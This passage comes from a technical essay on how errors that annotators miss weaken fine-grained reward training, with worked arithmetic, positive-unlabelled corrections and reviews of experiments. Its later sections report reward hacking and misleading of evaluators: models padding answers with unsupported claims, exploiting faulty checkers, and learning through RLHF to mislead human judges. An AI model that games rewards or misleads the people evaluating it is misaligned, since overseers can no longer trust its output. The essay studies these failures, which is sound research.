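In the tram summary, an overlooked causal claim only ties with its correct alternative, because leaving it out doesn't change the number of sentences. Suppose the model had instead written the claim as a separate sentence, "The tram brought in new customers." Ending the summary without this sentence earns 0, but adding it earns +1 whenever annotators overlook the error. At a detection rate of 0.3, the sentence earns +0.4 on average, or +1 every time from a reward model that gives yes-or-no verdicts, so the unsupported claim now earns more than leaving it out.

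More generally, if a new sentence has a probability q of being wrong and annotators never flag correct text, its average reward is:

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 2d_k) = 1 − 2q × d_k

If annotators catch every error, adding a sentence raises the expected reward only when the sentence is more likely to be right than wrong. If they catch 60% of errors, adding it raises the expected reward unless it is more than 83% likely to be wrong. If they catch fewer than half, even a sentence that is certainly false raises the expected reward.

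Even with perfect labels, a sum of +1 rewards favours ten correct sentences over five. In practice, the strength of this preference depends on how many errors annotators mark. In Wu and colleagues' reward-model training data, 32% of sentences were labelled "has error" for facts, so the average factual label was +0.36. For relevance, 48% of the smaller pieces had that label, so the average was +0.04. The factual reward should therefore favour longer answers, while the relevance reward should be nearly neutral for a typical piece and should penalise padding.

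The results fit this. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and the model copied large amounts of text from the source passages. When they removed the factual reward instead, answers became 23% shorter. But a third reward, for complete information, also encouraged longer answers, so the summed +1s may not explain all of the added length.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the trouble with step-by-step rewards in mathematics comes from summing them. The possible total grows with the number of steps, and in one of their examples training favoured passages of preliminary "thinking", which scored well, over attempts to solve the problem. They replaced the sum with the lowest reward of any step. Adding an approved sentence then can't raise the score, but it can't lower it either, so a model still isn't penalised for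 including an error that annotators miss. Summing doesn't always produce long answers, since some of the failures they describe were answers with one step or none.

### Dividing by the detection rate

Missed errors make training on corrections a case of learning from positive and unlabelled data, a known problem in machine learning. The learner has some confirmed examples of a class, plus a large collection in which further examples are mixed with everything else. In correction data, the class is "errors", the marked spans are the confirmed examples, and the unmarked text is the mixture.

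Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, met the problem in a database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes. The database lists proteins that belong in it, but nobody keeps a list of those that don't. They proved that a simple correction works under two assumptions. Applied to annotation, these are that annotators never flag correct text, and that they mark every error with the same probability d. A span can then have a mark only if it contains an error and the annotator catches it:

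P(marked | span) = P(error | span) × d

A developer can therefore train a classifier to predict marks and divide its output by d to get the probability of an error. Several useful results follow:

- Division by a constant doesn't change the order of the spans. A developer who only wants to rank them from most to least suspicious needs no correction.
- The cut-off for a yes-or-no verdict should be 0.5 × d instead of 0.5. If annotators catch 60% of errors, the reward model should flag every span whose predicted chance of a mark is above 0.3.
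- An unmarked span can count as partly wrong. If m is its predicted chance of a mark, the probability that it contains an error is ((1 − d) / d) × m / (1 − m). With d = 0.6 and m = 0.3, this is 29%, so the developer can train on the span as 29% error and 71% correct text.

Elkan and Noto also show how to estimate d without searching for missed errors. The developer averages the classifier's output over marked spans that were held out of training. If the classifier is accurate and those spans are unmistakable errors, it should output exactly d for each one. In a test on artificial data where the true value was 0.2, their estimate from 20 labelled examples was 0.193.

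#### When annotators don't mark errors at random

The assumption that every error is equally likely to get a mark is called "selected completely at random". It fails whenever annotators find some types of error easier to see than others. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) describes a similar bias in clicks on search advertisements, which depend on an advertisement's position as well as the user's interest.

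The three errors from before show what this does to the correction. If they are equally common and the classifier recognises each type, it predicts marks at rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The true overall detection rate is 0.6. But the marked spans contain three easy errors for every hard one, so averaging over them gives too high an estimate:

(0.9² + 0.6² + 0.3²) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.7

Dividing by 0.7 gives the hard error a 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%, probability of being an error. The true probability is 100%, but a yes-or-no reward model would still pass the error. Dividing by the true rate of 0.6 gives 50%, which is on the borderline. If misspellings make up 90% of errors, as in the earlier example with a pooled rate of 84%, the correction raises the probability for causal claims only from 30% to 36%.

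Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, let the chance of a mark depend on features of the example, such as the type of error. One marked error of type k then stands for 1/d_k errors, most of which may be in the unmarked text. With labels of +1 and −1, their weighting amounts to changing the label of a marked span from −1 to 1 − 2/d_k. This restores the full penalty on average:

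d_k × (1 − 2/d_k) + (1 − d_k) × 1 = −1

A marked easy error now gets −1.2, a medium one −2.3 and a hard one −5.7. The penalties on the few causal claims that annotators catch have to make up for all those they miss, so the reward becomes noisier and wrongly flagging a causal claim does more damage.

The developer also needs to know d_k. If d_k is 0.3 and the developer believes it is 0.6, the average label for the error is 0 instead of −1. If the developer believes it is 0.15, the average is −3, three times the intended size.

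Marks alone can't show what share of errors annotators caught. Thirty marked causal claims in 1,000 sentences could mean that the text contained 33 and annotators caught 90%, or that it contained 100 and they caught 30%. Bekker and colleagues explain that distinguishing between these possibilities requires further assumptions about the data. An annotation project can better estimate the share with planted errors and second readings, because they add information instead of assumptions.

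In later work, Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, estimate the chance that an item is labelled while training the classifier, and match or beat earlier methods on 20 datasets. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) offers a way to check whether the simple correction is safe. It also notes that even the more flexible assumption fails if labelling depends on something the data don't record. One such unrecorded fact is whether the annotator opened the council's report before approving the tram summary.

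Similar corrections exist for reinforcement learning with faulty automatic checks. Gupta and Joshi report that one becomes noisy as J shrinks. Another failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. Missed errors in a model's drafts may well follow such a pattern, since annotators tend to overlook the plausible mistakes that language models make.

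None of these methods can recover an error that annotators never mark. The classifier predicts a mark on such an error with probability 0, and 0 divided by any detection rate is still 0.

### The same sums with measured rates

The examples above assumed f = 0, but the study by Riley and colleagues suggests a higher value. On a second reading, its translators deleted between 10% and 25% of the existing marks. This puts f between 0.6% and 2.8%, assuming that those deletions were right, that a tenth of all spans contained errors, and that the first reader caught between half and three quarters of those errors. The table uses 2%, along with detection rates from the planted-error experiments and second readings. The last two columns give the factor by which training multiplies the odds of an error at β = 1, so lower is better.

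| Errors and readers | Detection rate | Penalty, as a share of the full penalty | Averaged rewards | Yes-or-no rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error, perfect annotators with no false flags | 100% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Wrong word order, Danish students | 71% | 69% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Translation errors, professional translators | 50–75% | 48–73% | 0.23–0.38 | 0.14 above 50% |
| Misspellings, Danish students | 33% | 31% | 0.54 | 1 |
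| Major errors of method, *BMJ* reviewers | 29–33% | 27–31% | 0.54–0.58 | 1 |
| Errors in AI-drafted messages, physicians | 25–35% | 23–33% | 0.52–0.63 | 1 |
| Translation errors, hurried contest annotators | About 10% | 8% | 0.85 | 1 |
| Contradictory figures, readers of a heart trial | 4.7% | 3% | 0.95 | 1 |
| Persistent misses | 0% | Below zero | 1.04 | 1 |

If annotators catch errors of substance about as often as the physicians did, averaged rewards reduce the odds of those errors by 37% to 48%, compared with 86% for perfect labels. At β = 0.6, which matches the factual reward of Wu and colleagues, the reduction is 54% to 67%, compared with 96%. A reward model that gives yes-or-no verdicts and recognises these errors wouldn't reduce their odds at all.

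Errors of substance also come to make up most of the errors that remain. Suppose a model starts with equal numbers of grammar errors, which annotators catch at the Danish students' rates of 55% to 71%, and errors of substance, which they catch at the physicians' rates of 25% to 35%. Averaged rewards raise the share of errors of substance from 50% to between 60% and 72% at β = 1, and to between 66% and 82% at β = 0.6. Yes-or-no rewards raise it to 88% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.6. The two sets of catch rates come from different readers doing different tasks, so the gap within one team of annotators could be smaller or larger.

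If all misses were due to chance, three rounds of correcting and copying would leave 2% to 13% of the errors at the translators' miss rates, and 27% to 42% at the physicians'. Persistent misses would raise both ranges. If a tenth of all spans are wrong, 3% of unmarked spans contain an error when the annotators are careful translators, and 9% when they are hurried ones.

The range for professional translators is the most awkward for a developer who uses yes-or-no rewards. It starts at 50%, the catch rate below which the reward stops penalising errors, and the true rate could be even lower. A reward model that recognises the errors would cut their odds by 86% if translators caught 52% of them, but not at all if they caught 48%.

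## Training experiments with missing error labels

The calculation predicts that when annotators rarely catch some type of error, training leaves most of those errors in place. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, by removing the marks for one type of error and training a language model on the remaining marks. Researchers have run similar tests with other kinds of label, and the results support parts of the calculation.

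### The experiment that is missing

The test would need text in which nearly all the errors are known, either because researchers planted them or several careful readers marked them. Suppose the text contains 100 errors of each of three types, one of which is unsupported causal claims. Researchers could train the same model four times, removing different marks each time. The table shows the calculation's predictions for a reward model that recognises all three types. Each figure is the factor by which training multiplies the odds of an error at β = 1, so lower is better.

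| Marks used in training | Causal claims, averaged rewards | Other errors, averaged rewards | Causal claims, yes-or-no rewards | Other errors, yes-or-no rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 70 removed at random | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 70 removed from causal claims | 0.55 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |
| The same 70 removed, and those spans left out of training | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

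Removing 70 marks gives an overall detection rate of 77% whether the marks come from one error type or all three, so any difference between those two runs would be due to which marks are missing. Training without the spans whose marks were removed would show how much of the harm comes from approving errors rather than from having fewer examples of them. The researchers would have to check the trained models' output against its sources, because annotators who tend to overlook the causal claims would undercount them.

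### Names and objects without labels

The closest experiments come from named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. A tagger learns from sentences in which annotators have labelled the names, and it usually treats every unlabelled word as "not a name". If an annotator labels only Jack in "Jack and Mary are from New York", the tagger learns to treat Mary and New York as non-names.

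Li, Liu and Shi (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition*, randomly deleted labels from two standard datasets and trained taggers on what remained. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of names the tagger finds with the share of its answers that are right. "Sampling" is their proposed fix.

| Labels deleted | CoNLL-2003, ordinary training | CoNLL-2003, sampling | OntoNotes 5.0, ordinary training | OntoNotes 5.0, sampling |
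|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.71 | 91.37 | 87.69 | 89.20 |
| 30% | 88.95 | 90.53 | 84.75 | 88.73 |
| 50% | 78.99 | 89.22 | 71.07 | 88.17 |
| 60% | 63.84 | 87.65 | 58.17 | 87.53 |

With ordinary training, the tagger still performed well with 30% of the labels missing, and its score fell most steeply as the missing share rose from 50% to 60%. This fits the calculation for yes-or-no rewards, because the tagger gives each word only its most likely label.

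To separate the causes, Li and colleagues also trained taggers that skipped the names whose labels had been deleted, instead of learning that they were not names. These taggers did much better. Even with 80% of the labels deleted, an older kind of network lost only 32% of its score on one dataset and 17% on the other, and a tagger built on the pretrained language model BERT lost about half as much. Most of the harm therefore came from the false "not a name" labels. A developer with real annotations can't use this method, because it requires knowing which names the annotators missed.

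Object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph, have the same problem because they are usually trained to treat everything outside the labelled boxes as background. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) removed up to half the boxes from a standard dataset. Their scores, again out of 100, measure how well a detector ranks real objects above false alarms.

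| Boxes removed | Unlabelled objects trained as background | Soft sampling | Removed objects ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.28 | – | – |
| 30% | 76.75 | 78.24 | 79.26 |
| 40% | 74.62 | 76.78 | 77.50 |
| 50% | 69.11 | 73.50 | 74.54 |

Ignoring the unlabelled objects recovered 55% of the lost performance when 30% of the boxes were missing, and 45% when half were. The detector also did better than its confidence scores suggested, because it still ranked unlabelled objects above real background, despite scoring them lower than labelled ones. Wu, Bodla and colleagues therefore advise developers to adjust the score cut-off for each type of object. Elkan and Noto's correction also works by lowering the cut-off.

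Other detectors may be less robust. According to *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the two-stage design used in this experiment is less affected by missing boxes than faster one-stage designs are.

Names and objects are easier to recognise than factual errors, and both experiments removed labels at random. A model would have few labelled examples of a type of error that annotators nearly always miss, even if the developer avoided every false label.

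### Sampling some of the unmarked text

Li and colleagues tested a fix that trains on all the labelled names but only a small random sample of the other spans. A sentence of n words contains n(n + 1)/2 possible spans. In a 20-word sentence, the method labels seven of about 210 spans as "not a name" and ignores the rest, so an overlooked name has only about a 3% chance of getting the wrong label.

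Labelling whole sentences leaves developers fewer spans to choose from, but sampling would still change the balance between error and correct labels. Suppose 1,000 sentences include 100 unsupported causal claims, and annotators have marked 30 of them. If the developer keeps all the marked sentences and a tenth of the others, the 30 marked claims enter training as errors and about seven unmarked ones enter as correct text. The share labelled as errors rises from 30% to 81%, so a yes-or-no reward model that recognises such claims would flag them.

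Sampling also throws away 90% of the correct sentences, which can make a reward model flag too many sentences as wrong. For example, a reward model might be unable to distinguish between the sentences in a group where 30% are wrong. If annotators have marked 90% of the errors, marked sentences make up 27% of the group before sampling and 79% afterwards. The reward model would then flag every sentence in the group, though most are correct.

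*Rethinking Negative Sampling for Handling Missing Entity Annotations* (2021), a follow-up study, found that negative sampling needs spans that are rarely missed names and that the tagger classifies with low confidence. When annotators mark errors instead of names, these aims probably conflict, because the unmarked sentences that a reward model classifies with low confidence are more likely to contain missed errors.

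Li and colleagues also tested labels that were missing systematically. Software had labelled 2,500 sentences about products by looking up names in a dictionary of 927 entries, so it missed the same names every time. Sampling raised the score to 64.68, from 54.59 for an ordinary tagger with a similar network. But the training data also included 1,200 sentences tagged by people, which could have taught the tagger names that the dictionary lacked. A developer whose annotators keep missing the same errors may have no comparable extra data.

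### Masking uncertain text

Masking excludes uncertain text from the loss, as Training with Annotations does with text after the first marked error. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) tested masking on a model that finds personal details in text. A language model had labelled some of the training examples incompletely. When training ignored the unmarked words in those examples instead of treating them as harmless, the share of personal text that the tagger found rose by 2.8 percentage points, and the accuracy of its marks fell by 0.3 points. These examples made up only a tenth of the training mix, so the tagger could learn from the rest what harmless text looks like.

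Masking too much can reduce performance. In the object-detection experiment, one rule ignored every region that didn't overlap a labelled object. With 30% of the boxes missing, it scored 74.68, which was worse than treating all unlabelled objects as background. It helped only when half the boxes were missing.

Soft sampling gives about a quarter of the normal weight to regions far from any labelled object, and nearly full weight to regions that partly overlap one. For text, a developer might trust unmarked words near a mark more than those on a page with no marks, since the annotator evidently looked there. However, an annotator who has just fixed a misspelling could be especially likely to overlook the causal claim beside it, so this rule would need testing on errors of meaning.

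### A loss that subtracts the missed errors

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, keep all the text in training and subtract the part of the loss that missed errors contribute. Let π be the share of all spans that contain an error, and let L(A, b) be the average loss from giving the label b to the spans in A. Applied to annotation, their loss is:

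loss = π × L(marked, error) + max{0, L(all, correct) − π × L(marked, correct)}

The term L(all, correct) treats every span as correct, but a share π of them are errors. The marked errors provide an estimate of how much those spans add to the loss, and subtracting it leaves the loss from correct text. Suppose a tenth of the spans are errors, and the average loss from treating spans as correct is 0.35 across all spans and 2.5 across the marked errors. The correct text then contributes 0.35 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.10.

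A large network can memorise the marked spans. If the loss for calling them correct rises to 6, the estimated loss for correct text becomes 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.25. A real loss can't be negative, but training would keep pushing the estimate down without a limit. The max sets that limit at zero. Kiryo and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled examples and 59,900 unlabelled ones. A flexible network trained without the limit did worse on new digits as training continued, but with the limit it ended with the lowest loss of the methods compared.

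The method requires the developer to know π, the true error rate. Like Elkan and Noto's correction, it also assumes that the marked errors are typical of all errors. In the earlier example where misspellings make up 90% of errors, causal claims are 10% of all errors but only 3.6% of the marked ones, so the subtraction removes only about 36% of the causal claims' contribution. The rest still counts as correct text. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the loss to examples that are rare and hard to distinguish from everything else, as the errors of a good model are.

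### Reward models that learn to pass wrong steps

Experiments on step-level reward models more closely resemble training with fine-grained rewards for prose. Many developers label reasoning steps automatically by having a model continue the solution several times from each step. They label the step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer. A wrong step is therefore labelled correct if a continuation corrects the mistake and reaches that answer.

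In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that such labels agreed with human ones only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on which model wrote the continuations. They trained a reward model on about a million steps labelled this way, then repaired the labels in two stages.

| Labels used in training | Errors found, GSM8K | Errors found, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions accepted, GSM8K |
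|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | 33.2% | 12.9% | 92.7% |
| Continuations that fixed the step no longer count | 55.6% | 20.8% | 94.5% |
| Repeated relabelling as well | 65.5% | 32.9% | 95.1% |

The reward model trained on the unrepaired labels accepted most correct solutions but missed most errors. When the researchers used it to choose the best of eight answers, 71.5% of its choices were right. The model that generated the answers was right 72.7% of the time when it gave only one answer, picking the most likely token at each step. Repairing the labels raised the reward model's figure to 75.9%, about the same as a majority vote among the eight answers.

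The relabelling stage replaces a label with the reward model's score wherever the two differ greatly. This corrects a missed error only if the reward model has learned to recognise that kind of error from other examples. If annotators almost never mark some type of error, the reward model will also score those errors as acceptable, and relabelling will leave the labels unchanged.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that on problems the labelling model usually solves, it tended to place the first error too late, most often just after the real one. They softened the labels of the two steps before each reported error. If two of eight continuations from a step succeed, and the model solves the whole problem 80% of the time, the step gets 0.25/0.8, or 0.31, instead of a full "correct". Together with a better choice of training examples, this raised the F1 score for finding errors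 from 19.9 to 59.1. According to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), steps labelled correct despite very few successful continuations act like wrong steps mislabelled as correct.

Human annotators may also mark a problem where its consequences appear rather than where it began. If so, the sentences just before a mark should also get softer approval. But the misses in these experiments came from a model's ability to correct itself, and humans may miss errors in a different pattern.

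### Why random mistakes do less harm

Reward models can learn from ratings that contain many random mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on ratings of answers, some of which the researchers had randomised. With 25% of the ratings random, the reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers. It scored 75.7% with 50% random and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them random. Scores on difficult conversations fell faster than scores on safety.

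Random mistakes partly cancel out. If each label flips with probability η, the average label is multiplied by 1 − 2η, so it keeps the correct sign as long as η is below 0.5. To make up for the weaker signal, the reward model needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

Misses concentrated in one type of error don't cancel out. If annotators overlook 70% of unsupported causal claims, extra labels from the same annotators only reinforce the reward model's prediction that such claims usually go unmarked. Systematic mistakes are harmful when they favour one kind of text over another, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* found that systematically shifting the ratings had almost no effect, presumably because the better answer still received the higher rating.

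*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences, are wrong, though some of these may be honest differences of opinion. Most methods for handling wrong labels assume a uniform error rate, but newer ones let it vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a wrong label from features such as the length of the answer, since long answers are more tiring to judge. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few reliable labels to help estimate, for each example, the chance that a bad answer was recorded as good. For a span with an error, that chance is 1 − d, so a developer could use the same approach for missed errors, as long as the reliable labels include the types of error annotators usually miss.

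#### When the model can seek out the mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to produce more of any output that is wrongly rewarded. Egashira and colleagues showed this by training small models to add and subtract decimals using a deliberately faulty checker. Random checker mistakes mostly delayed learning. A checker that approved every answer containing a chosen word did more damage, and the outcome depended on the word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% when the checker approved every answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python".

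The models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly went on to reason correctly. Those that learned to write "python" wrote code and made up its output, so the reward reinforced a habit that led to wrong answers. When a checker approved answers close to the right number, nearly every answer earned the reward within about 50 steps, and the model had little left to learn from. Approving near misses on only one side of the right number was worse than approving them on both sides, although it approved fewer wrong answers at the start.

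A near miss that the checker approves is much like a plausible error that annotators overlook. The reward can't move the model from the plausible version to the right one. But missed errors don't always spread. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with weak tests of computer programs, in which the share of wrongly approved programs did not grow over 800 training steps. Training reinforces an approved error only if the model produces it often enough. Language models readily make plausible but unsupported claims, so this condition offers little protection against errors like the one in the tram summary.

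The evidence that random noise is harmless is also weaker than it looks. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models from the Qwen family tolerated up to 70% corrupted rewards in mathematics and science, while Llama models deteriorated at 50%. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Llama model collapsed with 30% of its rewards flipped. One Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics test when its rewards were random, possibly because its earlier training data included the test problems. Some of Qwen's apparent tolerance may therefore come from earlier training.

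*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used wrong reference answers that models had generated. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a perfect checker is used only occasionally during training. Using it at every tenth step overcame most of the stalls, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The equivalent for annotated prose would be for experts to check a regular share of the answers against their sources.

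### Training against human judgement

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether people accept more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each program. The table covers questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

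| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they were not putting in less effort.

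The programming task more closely matches the case of missed errors. Students in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. The reward therefore did not penalize bugs that appeared only in harder tests. After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, avoided the mistakes evaluators usually looked for, and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers trained on the true reward instead, the model became more accurate and its errors misled people far less.

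In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the original paper's results. They found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered, and that the reward models never saw the passages. The models therefore could not learn which answers were right, which left persuasive arguments as the main thing to reward.

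The researchers reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task. About 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short, but the researchers would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of that result.

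Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that cutting long inputs is common and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. This is a fair description of some annotation, but the original paper didn't mention the restriction and presented its training as standard. The question-answering results are therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general, but better evidence about what happens when a reward model has to judge a claim without its source.

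*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives separate evidence that approval and accuracy can diverge. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's answers the top rating, while misleading language became more common. On political questions, unverified claims rose by 4.2%. None of these experiments used span-level marks, and Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether finer feedback would be harder to exploit.

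### Interpreting a teacher's silence

Spencer and colleagues developed methods for robots whose human expert can take over the controls, and treated a failure to intervene as approval. That assumption is probably safer in robotics than in text. An expert who sees a robot drifting towards a wall has a strong reason to act, whereas an unsupported sentence has no visible effect to alert an annotator.

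Loftin and colleagues instead inferred what silence means for each trainer. An invented example shows why this helps. One trainer praises 80% of correct actions and criticises 10% of wrong ones, while another praises 10% and criticises 80%. If half of all actions are correct, an action has an 18% chance of being correct when the first trainer ignores it and an 82% chance when the second does.

Annotators who mark errors resemble the second trainer, but how strongly a missing mark indicates that a passage is correct depends on the type of error. Suppose half of the causal claims in some summaries are unsupported, and an annotator leaves 98% of the sound claims and 70% of the unsupported ones unmarked. An unmarked claim then has only a 58% chance of being sound. The developer can plant errors to measure the rates needed for this calculation.

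A developer could also ask annotators to mark the sentences they have checked, then mask the rest during training. Suppose an annotator reads 60 of 100 sentences carefully and skims the other 40. The annotator catches three of the six errors in the first group and none of the four in the second. Without the marks, the training data contain 97 approved sentences, seven of them wrong. With the marks, they contain 57 approved sentences, three of them wrong, and the share of errors caught in the labelled text rises from 30% to 50%.

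The marks would take extra time, and a hurried annotator could tick every sentence. They also can't reveal errors that an annotator missed despite reading carefully, and the wrong labels in PRM800K show that explicit approval can be mistaken too. A more specific mark, such as "compared with the source", might work better for the tram summary because it would prompt the annotator to look for the missing explanation in the council's report.
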